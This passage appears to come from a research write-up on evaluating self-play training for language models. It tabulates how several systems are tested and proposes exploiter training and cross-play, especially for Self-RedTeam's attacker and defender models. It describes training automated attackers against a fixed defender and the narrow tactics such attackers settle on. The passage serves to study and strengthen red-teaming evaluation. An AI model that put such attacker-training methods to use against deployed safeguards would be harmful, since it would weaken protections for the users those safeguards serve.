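The main results for these systems include some tests from outside training, but none with an opponent trained to beat the finished self-play policy.

| System | What decides success in training | Main tests from outside training |
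|---|---|---|
| SPIRAL | Game rules | Reasoning benchmarks, Gemini-2.0-Flash, unseen games, specialists in other games |
| SCO-PAL | Game rules | Random player, tree search, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 |
| GameSmith | Game rules | Reasoning benchmarks, unseen game variants |
| Language Self-Play | A reward model | The untrained model, with GPT-4o as judge |
| SPADE | Code that the model writes | Benchmarks of reasoning and tool use |
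| Self-RedTeam | A safety classifier | Fixed collections of requests, three automated attackers |

Cross-play between separate runs of the same method is also missing, although it needs no further training if the developers have saved the models from several runs. For Self-RedTeam, it would match the attacker from one run with the defender from another. If attackers did much better against unfamiliar defenders than against their own, that would mean each defender had adapted mainly to its own attacker.

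Existing experiments show that training an exploiter is feasible. SPIRAL's fixed-opponent runs trained a learner against Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, and in 384 steps it went from losing every game to winning 62.5% of them. This made fixed-opponent training worse than self-play for improving reasoning, but the result is evidence of how exploitable Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite is in those games. The published win rates are all multiples of one eighth, so they may come from very few games. Running the same code against the finished self-play model would measure that model's exploitability, using roughly as much compute as one more training run.

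Liu and colleagues likewise trained an attacker against a fixed defender as a baseline for Self-RedTeam, and the same procedure could test the finished defender. This attacker used a single tactic in 86% of its attacks, while the attacker trained by self-play used several, none in more than 30%. An attacker that settles on one tactic tests only one weakness, as happened with KataGo, so a tester would need to train several attackers from different starting points and score them all with a judge that the defender had never trained with.
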